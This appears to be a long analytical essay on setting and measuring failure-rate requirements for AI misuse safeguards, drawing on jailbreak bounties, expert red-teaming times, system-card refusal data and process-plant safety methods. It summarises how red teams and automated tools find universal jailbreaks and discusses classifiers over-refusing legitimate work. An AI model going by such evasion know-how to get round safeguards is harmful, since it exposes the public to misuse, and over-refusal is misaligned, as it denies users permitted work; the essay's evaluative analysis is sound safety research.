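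The newest system is probably stronger than the first, but the drop from thirteen vulnerabilities to one is weaker evidence of this than it seems. If the newest system were no better, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and would have about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests, and the classifiers guarded different models.

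The third row shows that the result of a test can depend heavily on who does the testing. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone might have wrongly concluded that nobody could find one.

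The same paper also measures something closer to a PFD. It replays about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming by people whose work was not in the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, at a setting that would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection. A probe and a classifier together did better. These results could support a claim that a safeguard meets a required PFD against people who copy old jailbreaks, but not against people who develop new ones. They may also slightly overstate how well the safeguards work, because an attack counts as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, even if the user has already seen part of the answer.

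A count of jailbreaks does not measure how useful the resulting answers are. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other, where guessing would score 25%. An attacker using the second jailbreak would have got little expert help, but the large difference between the two suggests that other jailbreaks could reduce the score less. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so two developers that each report one jailbreak may face very different dangers.

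### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

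The time AISI took to break each system shows progress that a count of broken systems would miss, because AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Time measures effort, so it could support a required level based on an attacker's skill and budget, or a required evasion cost. It can't support a PFD, because nobody knows how many attackers would spend seven hours or have AISI's skills.

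The increase applies only to some requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, explains that companies have invested in protecting against particular kinds of misuse. Jailbreaks for other harmful requests can still take only about ten minutes. Times also vary between different companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer therefore needs to measure the time separately for each serious harm, since protection against biological weapons may be far better than protection against fraud.

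Several hours is also short compared with the time a serious attacker would plan to spend. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT after about six hours. The example requirement for a biological weapon was 160 hours, but it assumed an attacker with only public knowledge and less experience than AISI's team. An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak for many requests. If the jailbreak takes seven hours to find and the attacker uses it for 40 requests, evasion takes an average of about ten minutes per request, compared with the 13 hours required in the worked case.

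It is unclear how well the time one team needs to break a safeguard predicts the time the next attacker will need. Six hours may mean six person-hours of work or thirty, depending on the size of the team. New tools can also reduce the time quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the time experts needed without it is no longer a reliable estimate. Each measured time should therefore be reported with the date, the number of people and the tools they had.

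### The newest system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Most of its safeguard results are failure rates on fixed sets of requests. The simplest sets contain undisguised harmful requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model, reports a result of 99.78% on this kind of test, which is a PFD of 0.22%. This could support a claim that the safeguard meets the PFD required for users who ask openly and give up when the model refuses. Developers learn little from further improvement on such a test, because the more dangerous users don't behave that way.

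OpenAI uses harder requests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (a PFD of 8.5%), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (a PFD of 41%). However, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacking programs produced OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets to defeat earlier GPT models. The older models were therefore bound to do badly on them, and Astra would presumably also score worse on a set designed to defeat it.

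OpenAI took two sensible precautions. Half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it harder for Astra to score well just by remembering prompts it was trained on. OpenAI also ran a separate test in which the attacker could read Astra's answers and change its approach. The attacker had n attempts, and Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. This gives a failure rate for the whole series of attempts, which suits the tolerable frequency better than a rate per request. A company could require, for instance, that attackers with 100 attempts succeed less than 1% of the time. The result would still depend on how good the attacking program was.

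These tests cover only the model's own refusal training, with the classifiers and monitors switched off. They don't measure the PFD of the complete product, which should be lower. How much lower depends on whether the jailbreaks that get past Astra also get past the classifiers. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately so that their failures are less alike. It would have to test them together to find out whether this works.

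For biology, the system card reports failures and false refusals side by side.

| Share of biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests answered unsafely | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use requests answered unsafely | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Dual-use requests are ones whose answers could be used for research or for a weapon. Astra gives unsafe answers to far fewer severe requests than Sol does, but it refuses twice as many harmless ones. How strong the evidence from a measured failure rate of 0.2% is also depends on the size of the test. One failure in 500 requests and 100 failures in 50,000 both give 0.2%, but the first result is compatible with a PFD of almost 1%, while the second puts the upper limit at about 0.24%. The safeguard could therefore miss a required PFD of 0.5% in the first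 case and comfortably meet it in the second.

Another approach is to test what a model can do with its safeguards on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks in this test, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request. This measures how much capability remains for someone who doesn't try to hide what they are doing. It could only be a starting point for an uplift calculation, because an attacker who evades the classifiers gets the stronger model.

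Developers sometimes reuse safeguards. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. Evidence about Opus 5 should partly carry over, since Cunningham and colleagues consider the classifiers more important than the model they guard. But a more capable model might give better answers to disguised requests. A developer that reuses a classifier should at least repeat the strongest known attacks on the classifier and new model together.

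### False refusals and spurious trips

A broken sensor can cause a spurious trip, the plant equivalent of a false refusal, by reporting high pressure in a vessel where the pressure is normal. The trip stops production and can also create danger, because starting and stopping a chemical process are among the riskiest things its operators do. Some engineers therefore give a protective function a second level, which limits how often it may trip for no reason. In one such scheme, level 1 applies if a spurious trip costs €100,000 to €500,000 and level 6 if it costs €20 million to €50 million. The main standards don't define these levels, so each company sets its own.

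Engineers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how they combine sensors, and the same is true of classifiers. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 0.1% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 10 million legitimate requests a day.

| When the chatbot refuses | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked per day |
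|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone objects | 10% | 10,000 |
| Either of two classifiers objects | 1% | about 20,000 |
| Both of two classifiers object | 19% | 10 |

If 10 million people each send a chatbot one legitimate request a day, a false-refusal rate of 0.1% blocks 10,000 of those requests daily, or 3.65 million a year. If the chatbot also receives 1,000 malicious requests a year, it blocks thousands of legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. This may be acceptable if the malicious requests could lead to a mass killing, but hardly if they concern minor fraud.

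*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be a third lower or 50% higher. At 10 million requests a day, it would mean 38,000 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 5,000 a day at the same volume. The 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system caught, so the rate of false refusals is slightly lower.

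Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% exaggerates how much the new design reduced refusals. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.073% for their own version of the old system, so most of the drop came from something else. Two of their intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the newest one, whose main advantage is that it uses less compute.

A low average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few people. If all 5,000 daily refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concern biology or chemistry, one in twenty of those requests would be refused. According to the commentary on Claude Opus 4.5, that model refused 0.23% of harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Rates can be much higher on specialised work. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, notes that safety classifiers intervened 42% of the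 time on a benchmark called FrontierBench before Opus 5 and 5% of the time with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never intervened on that benchmark.

According to the commentary, Opus 5's resistance to attack changed little. If so, the earlier classifiers were refusing legitimate work for almost no benefit. But the tests may have been too coarse to detect a loss. A test that can't distinguish a PFD of 0.1% from one of 0.3% would show no change even if three times as many attacks got through.

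OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra gives safer answers to harmful requests and makes fewer unnecessary refusals, but the biology results don't show fewer unnecessary refusals. A single false-refusal rate for all topics could hide this, so a requirement should set a separate false-refusal limit for fields where legitimate and harmful work overlap.

### Computing overhead

Every classifier also uses computing power. Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, so a company spending $100 million a year on answering requests would have had to spend $23.7 million more to protect against a small number of harmful ones.

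The newest version uses about 3.5% as much computing power as the system it replaced. If that system's overhead was also about 24%, the new one adds less than 1%. The saving comes from checking requests in two stages. The probe checks every request using almost no computing power and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to refuse.

The larger classifier never checks what the probe lets through, so if the probe missed 2% of attacks, the whole system would miss at least 2%, however good the second stage was. The developer can set the probe to flag more traffic, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing power. Sending 11% of the traffic onwards instead of 5.5% would roughly double the work of the larger classifier without directly refusing anyone. A developer that needs a lower PFD can therefore achieve part of the reduction by using more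 computing power instead of accepting more false refusals.

### Trusted access

Some people have good reasons to ask for what a safeguard should block. A security engineer may need a working attack to show that a weakness is real, and a vaccine researcher may need details about a dangerous virus. With trusted access, a developer checks who these people are and loosens the safeguards only for them. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without the classifiers for biological weapons, after staff review whether the customer is a legitimate organisation, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information. Anthropic also has a verification programme for cybersecurity work.

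OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration attack on a software weakness under the normal safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced hacking requests, so the programme loosens the safeguards without removing them.

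The low figures under normal safeguards show how much legitimate work a strict setting can prevent. OpenAI said before the release that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wants. Trusted access makes a strict setting easier to justify, because the people it would hurt most have another way to work. The setting still blocks legitimate work by people who can't pass the checks, such as students and independent researchers.

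A developer can also tighten the safeguards for accounts that look suspicious. At its stricter biology setting, Astra refuses more dual-use requests, and it gave safe answers to 97.7% of the test prompts. It also refuses most dual-use hacking requests from accounts that OpenAI considers a higher cybersecurity risk. These measures concentrate the extra false refusals on a small group, but they depend on identifying the right accounts.

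Trusted access moves some of the risk from the classifier to the checks on users. Suppose ordinary users make 1,000 malicious attempts a year against a PFD of 0.1%, so one succeeds. Suppose the developer also gives 2,000 vetted users looser safeguards, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing the access or losing the account to a criminal. That adds two successes a year. Making the public classifier ten times better would reduce the total only from 3 to 2.1, while halving the risk from vetted accounts would reduce it to 2. These figures are invented, but OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts and use beyond the approved purpose among the threats it considers.

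A red team that only types requests into the public chatbot would miss this route. Testers would also have to apply for access under a false identity, or start from a vetted user's account and see how long they could work before anyone noticed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring good security practices from vetted users and watching for warning signs such as a login from an unexpected country. Customers who work with classified information may not accept detailed monitoring. For them, the Forum suggests access controls that protect privacy, which would leave the developer relying mainly on its original decision to trust those customers.

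## Choosing the consequence, exposure and tolerable-risk figures

Testing can show how often a safeguard fails. To work out how often it may fail, a developer has to put figures into this formula:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ (attempts per year × chance of harm after a bypass)

A bypass is an attempt that gets past the safeguards. Companies have some data on attempts, although their counts of banned accounts vary enormously depending on what they include. The chance that a bypass leads to harm has to be estimated for events that have mostly never happened. The tolerable frequency of harm is a choice.

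### Consequence

An engineer can calculate the harm a bursting pressure vessel would do to someone beside it, but the size of a deliberate epidemic is much harder to predict because it depends on the pathogen, the place and the response. The sizes may be heavy-tailed, meaning a few events account for most of the harm. Suppose that 90% of successful attacks kill 10 people, 9% kill 1,000 and 1% kill a million. The typical attack then kills 10 people, but the average death toll is about 10,100. If 50 such attacks had already happened, there would be a 61% chance that none of them had killed a million people. The average death toll in a record without one of those attacks would be about 100, roughly a hundredth of the true average.

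A single consequence rating does not show this, so a developer could set a separate limit for each size of event. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold by both likelihood and severity, and notes that one can plot it on a graph. The table below continues the invented example and makes the tolerable frequency inversely proportional to the number of deaths.

| Deaths | Successful attacks that kill at least this many | Tolerable frequency per year | Successful attacks allowed per year |
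|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |

The safeguards have to satisfy all three rows, so the last one sets the requirement. It is a thousand times stricter than the first and depends on a 1% share that nobody could estimate from experience.

Official definitions of a catastrophe set very different thresholds. xAI's August 2025 framework sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its December 2025 version uses the definition in SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and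 colleagues, 2025). An attack that killed 60 people and did little other damage would be a catastrophe only under the Californian definition.

The estimate of the consequence also has to be separate from the probability of reaching it. A developer that assumed a million deaths for every bypass would be treating each forbidden answer as a completed attack. The probability of harm after a bypass accounts for the steps in between, such as obtaining materials and avoiding arrest.

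### Exposure and avoidability

In the invented risk graph for the pressure vessel, the required level fell by one step if people were rarely nearby, and by another if they could usually escape. Neither reduction applies to a public chatbot, because a pathogen or an attack on a hospital's computers can hurt people who have never used the chatbot, wherever they are, and they can't escape.

With both ratings fixed at their worst, only six of the graph's 24 paths remain. Hazards then differ only in consequence and the rate of unwanted events, and most of the hazards that worry developers would also get the highest consequence rating.

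Redefining the exposure rating to measure access, meaning how many people can reach the model, would count the same reduction in risk twice. Access clearly affects the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes judging protections against both a model's capabilities and its access, and a June framework from xAI (2026) allows the company to reserve a model's full functions for trusted parties. But the formula already includes the number of malicious attempts, which is lower for a model open to 200 vetted laboratories than for a public one.

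Avoidability can be replaced in a similar way. The victims may be unable to protect themselves, but a hospital can restore its files from backups, and health authorities can sometimes contain an outbreak. These responses vary a great deal between hazards, and they belong in the estimate of the chance that a bypass leads to harm. The exposure and avoidability ratings never change, so it seems better to leave them out of the assessment.

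### Tolerable frequency

A developer might copy figures that other industries have published. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives figures for aviation and nuclear power. The two process-plant figures, cited earlier, come from an ISAGCA blog post and the *Cyber LOPA* case study.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour |
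| British nuclear power | death of a member of the public: unacceptable above | 10⁻⁴ per plant-year |
| British nuclear power | death of a member of the public: broadly acceptable below | 10⁻⁶ per plant-year |
| Process plant, typical working figure | harmful event | about 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Process plant, case study | reactor overflow that could kill two or more people | 10⁻⁶ per year |

AI has almost no comparable figures, apart from the illustrative thresholds for cyberattacks by Anterola and colleagues. Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that none expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for example, gives a number of victims but not how often the company would accept such an event. None of the twelve frameworks describes a process for choosing a tolerance, either.

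Copying a figure from another industry is risky because the units don't carry over. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and its developer borrows the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour, replacing each flight-hour with a request. The developer would then accept between three and four catastrophes a year. If it borrowed the upper nuclear limit instead and replaced each plant with a model, it would accept one in 10,000 years. Both limits come from respected regulators, but the resulting catastrophe rates differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

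The nuclear limit also applies to the death of a single member of the public, so a developer that used it for an epidemic would be accepting the same probability of a million deaths as of one. A limit on each model's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If 50 models each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the public would face one about every 200 years on average.

The British scheme's two risk limits would be worth copying, even with different numbers. Between the limits, a nuclear operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI regulator could likewise forbid a release above the upper limit, ask no further questions below the lower one, and require the developer to justify the release in between. This would suit a field in which a risk estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

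Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't state its risk tolerance, outsiders find it hard to examine the tolerance implied by its choice of safeguards. With an explicit figure, people can also see when a company weakens its standards.

### How far the answer moves

The next table shows the required PFD for 10 to 1,000 attempts a year, a 0.001 to 0.1 chance of harm after a bypass, and a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.01 harmful events a year. The first column is the number of harmful events a year if nothing stopped the attempts, calculated by multiplying attempts by the chance of harm.

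| Harmful events a year without safeguards | Tolerance 0.01 | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (e.g. 10 attempts × 0.001) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 (e.g. 100 × 0.001) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 (e.g. 100 × 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 (e.g. 100 × 0.1) | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 100 (e.g. 1,000 × 0.1) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

In the top left corner, the required PFD is 1, so the developer needs no safeguards. In the bottom right corner, it is 0.000001, ten times stricter than the strict end of SIL 4. Each input varies by a factor of 100, but together they change the required PFD by a factor of a million. Red-teaming would not narrow this range, because none of the inputs describes the safeguard.

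The highest and lowest required PFDs occur only when all three inputs are at extremes that push the result the same way. If each input can take its low, middle or high value, 19 of the 27 combinations give a required PFD between 0.01 and 0.0001. These counts show that the full range overstates the developer's uncertainty, but they aren't probabilities, because each input's three values may not be equally likely.

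The way a developer counts attempts narrows the range further. A broad count of 1,000 attempts would include many people who are curious or joking, so the average chance of harm should be low. A narrow count of 10 would include only people with a serious plan, so their chance should be higher. The product is 1 for both 1,000 attempts at 0.001 and 10 attempts at 0.1. If the two inputs offset each other exactly, the required PFD depends only on the tolerance and lies between 0.01 and 0.0001. A developer that combined the broad count with the chance of harm for serious attackers would make its requirement 100 times too strict, and the opposite mistake would make it 100 times too lax.

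### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, in which assessors rate frequency and severity in words and read off a colour or a level. Braband objected to multiplying such ratings. Cox, who criticised the formula for terrorism risk, found that matrices can mislead even when assessors don't multiply the ratings.

One weakness of risk matrices is poor resolution. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports Cox's finding that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. For example, if the highest severity on a matrix is "more than 1,000 deaths", an attack that kills 2,000 people gets the same rating as one that kills 20 million.

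A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as high above 0.5. A hazard gets a high rating if both are high, a low rating if both are low, and a medium rating otherwise.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and minor | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | medium |
| In between | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.141 | low |
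| Rare and severe | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | medium |

The hazard with the low rating is more than twice as large as the other two. Among hazards whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75, those with a medium rating are always smaller than those with a low one. Someone who guessed which of two such hazards was larger would be right half the time, but the matrix would be wrong whenever it rated them differently.

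Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank smaller risks above larger ones when severe events are rarer than mild ones. AI misuse probably fits that pattern, since scams are common and mostly small, while attacks with weapons are rare and potentially enormous. A company that used a risk matrix might therefore neglect risks of moderate frequency and severity, such as extortion of local hospitals.

The example is deliberately unfavourable, and matrices do better when frequency and severity rise together. A designer can also reduce the problem by making each band cover a factor of ten and rating hazards by the sum of their two bands. One hazard can then outrank another only if its risk is at least a tenth of the other's. A calibrated risk graph works in much the same way.

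Better bands don't help if people interpret the words that describe them differently. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people can understand a verbal description of risk very differently even after reading guidelines on what it means. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of the answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so the scale had little more than two values in practice.

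### Expert estimates and probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment uses estimated probabilities instead of words. The assessor breaks an accident into a sequence of events, estimates the probability of each and combines the results. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely a chain of faults is to damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for AI. Assessors choose bands that each cover about a factor of ten, use reference examples to keep their choices consistent, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

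These bands are more informative than the ratings in a matrix because their edges are numbers. Suppose an assessor expects 10 to 100 attempts a year, each with a 0.001 to 0.01 chance of causing harm. Without safeguards, the assessor would expect between 0.01 and 1 harmful events a year. If the tolerable rate is 0.001 a year, the required PFD is between 0.1 and 0.001. A rating of "medium" would hide how wide that range is. Range compression remains, because two hazards in the same pair of bands can differ in expected frequency by a factor of nearly 100.

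Breaking a scenario into steps shows where its uncertainty comes from. In a hypothetical case, someone who has bypassed the safeguards still has to obtain materials (a 20% chance), make the weapon (30%), avoid discovery (30%) and use it successfully (50%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.9% chance of harm. If the assessor underestimated all four by a factor of two, the true figure would be about 14%; if the assessor overestimated them all by the same factor, it would be about 0.06%. If the errors were independent, they would typically combine to a factor of only about four. But an assessor who overestimates amateurs' competence will probably err in the same direction at several steps.

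Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems are harder to assess than the machines probabilistic risk assessment was designed for. An engineer can use the failure rates of generators, lines and transformers to work out how often a power grid will fail, but a language model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and its overall failure rate can change over time. The method therefore seems more promising for the attacker's steps after a bypass than for the safeguard's PFD.

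Expert elicitation, the structured questioning of specialists, can supply the probabilities when there are no records, but the specialists may disagree widely. For example, Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI coaching spanned a factor of roughly 250, so the spread is as important as the central figure.

Even the choice of average affects the requirement. Suppose five experts put the chance of harm after a bypass at 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The median is 0.01 and the mean is about 0.029. With 100 attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.001, the required PFD is 0.001 using the median and about 0.00035 using the mean. If the tolerance limits the expected number of events and the company gives every expert equal weight, it should use the mean. If the expert who said 0.1 had said 0.011 instead, the mean would fall to 0.011 but the median would not change.

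### Capability thresholds

Developers have mostly avoided these estimates by tying their safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds such thresholds in the policies of nine out of twelve companies. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this approach with established risk management, where companies use explicit methods to determine a tolerable level of risk.

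OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development as well for those that reach Critical. In September 2026, it named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This capability led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, although nobody had estimated how many people would misuse the model.

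Some capability thresholds contain figures. For example, a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024. Developers mostly use adjectives and adverbs for the safeguards themselves. The table gives examples from frameworks current in 2025.

| Company | What the safeguards must achieve | Undefined terms |
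|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently obtain information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | "highly unlikely", "consistently", "greatly" |
| OpenAI | the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | "sufficiently" |
| Meta | the risk falls to moderate levels | "moderate" |
| xAI | models robustly resist manipulation and attack | "robustly" |

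In their assessment, first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues object to such wording and fault Meta for not defining "moderate". The twelve companies scored between 8% and 34% across all the criteria, and none scored above 10% on measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse.

The missing figures matter because two developers could both truthfully claim that an attacker is "highly unlikely" to succeed and still get very different results. If 100 serious attackers a year try to get past a safeguard, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, about ten succeed every year. If the chance is one in 1,000, about one succeeds every ten years.

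The thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Ziosi and colleagues call this use of baselines inconsistent. A company that compares its model with current competitors will find less additional risk each time one releases a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lower standards across the industry, although they also cite the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a fixed threshold may put a careful company at a disadvantage.

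In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI has since said that it evaluates at each stage whether its combined protections are "sufficient", and that its internal safety group may review the decision. Outsiders still don't know how many failures OpenAI would accept and still consider its protections sufficient.

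### The one-in-twenty rule

xAI's 2025 frameworks are an exception. In August, xAI made it a condition of release that its model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It measured this on an internal test that it had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Stelling and colleagues say that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards, which overlooks this one.

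The figure is hard to interpret. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that xAI doesn't say whether the limit applies with or without jailbreaks. A model could easily pass a test containing only plain questions and still fail against the first experienced attacker. The post adds that xAI didn't report whether one of its models had met the limit, and says that meeting it would be "little evidence of safety".

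The formula supports this criticism even on the generous assumption that the limit covers jailbreaks, so that the PFD is 5% per query. If each new wording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 wordings would have a slightly better than even chance of success. If 5% were instead the PFD for a whole attempt, then with 100 attempts a year and a 1% chance of harm after a bypass, xAI would be accepting 0.05 harmful events a year, or one every 20 years. The events xAI was concerned with are those that kill more than 100 people.

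xAI doesn't appear to have derived the limit from a tolerable frequency. Between August and December 2025 its definition of a catastrophe changed from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the limit stayed at one in 20. In the June 2026 framework, xAI dropped the limit without explanation. The company now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk and to apply "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't publish the margins or the acceptable level. The new method is closer to the one in functional safety, but outsiders have less to check than before.

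Google DeepMind has also removed a figure from its framework. An earlier version gave a doubling of the rate from 2020 to 2024 as an example of a substantial acceleration of AI research. According to Stelling and colleagues, the newer version refers only to substantial acceleration compared with historical rates.

### European and Californian rules

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Measure 4.1 of the code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But the measure defines the tiers by a model's capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. A developer can therefore define a measurable tier for the ability to help with a virus without stating how often its safeguards may fail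 at that tier.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but it lets them choose the thresholds. The law's definition of catastrophic risk specifies the number of victims and the amount of damage, but for probability it requires only a "foreseeable and material risk".

SB 53 may even discourage companies from publishing figures. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator could test whether a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, but it would be much harder to prove that a model had failed to resist attacks "robustly". A company that wanted to avoid fines would therefore have good reason to use vague wording, unless the law required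 every company to publish a figure.

### Numbers or tiers

Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the assessment of advanced AI is still developing. This is a reasonable argument for using them to decide when a model needs protection. Experts may agree that a model gives a novice substantial help long before they agree on how many novices will attempt an attack. If OpenAI had waited for reliable attack rates before strengthening Astra's safeguards, an attack might have happened first.

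A number can also give false confidence. Someone who reads that a safeguard needs a PFD of 0.001 may not realise that other plausible inputs would give 0.1 or 0.00001. Companies can choose inputs that produce a convenient answer, or meet a target by making the test easier. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies score poorly on risk analysis partly because suitable methods may not exist yet. If so, companies required to give a figure would mostly invent one.

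But qualitative tiers still require these judgements. A committee that declares a safeguard sufficient has implicitly decided how many attacks to expect and how many successful ones to tolerate, and its members may have had different figures in mind. A developer could use a capability tier to trigger protection and a range of figures to decide how strong the protection has to be. This is consistent with *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which doesn't argue for relying on risk thresholds alone.

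A wide range can still settle some decisions. A safeguard that misses one attempt in 20 would be good enough in only 4 of the 27 combinations of low, middle and high inputs. One that misses one in 1,000 would be good enough in 17 combinations, and one that misses one in 10,000 would be good enough in 23. A developer can therefore see that a miss rate of one in 20 is a poor choice for a weapon classifier without knowing the exact inputs. If the developer published the ranges behind its decision, a biologist could challenge the chance of harm and a regulator could challenge the tolerance, without guessing what the developer meant by "sufficient".
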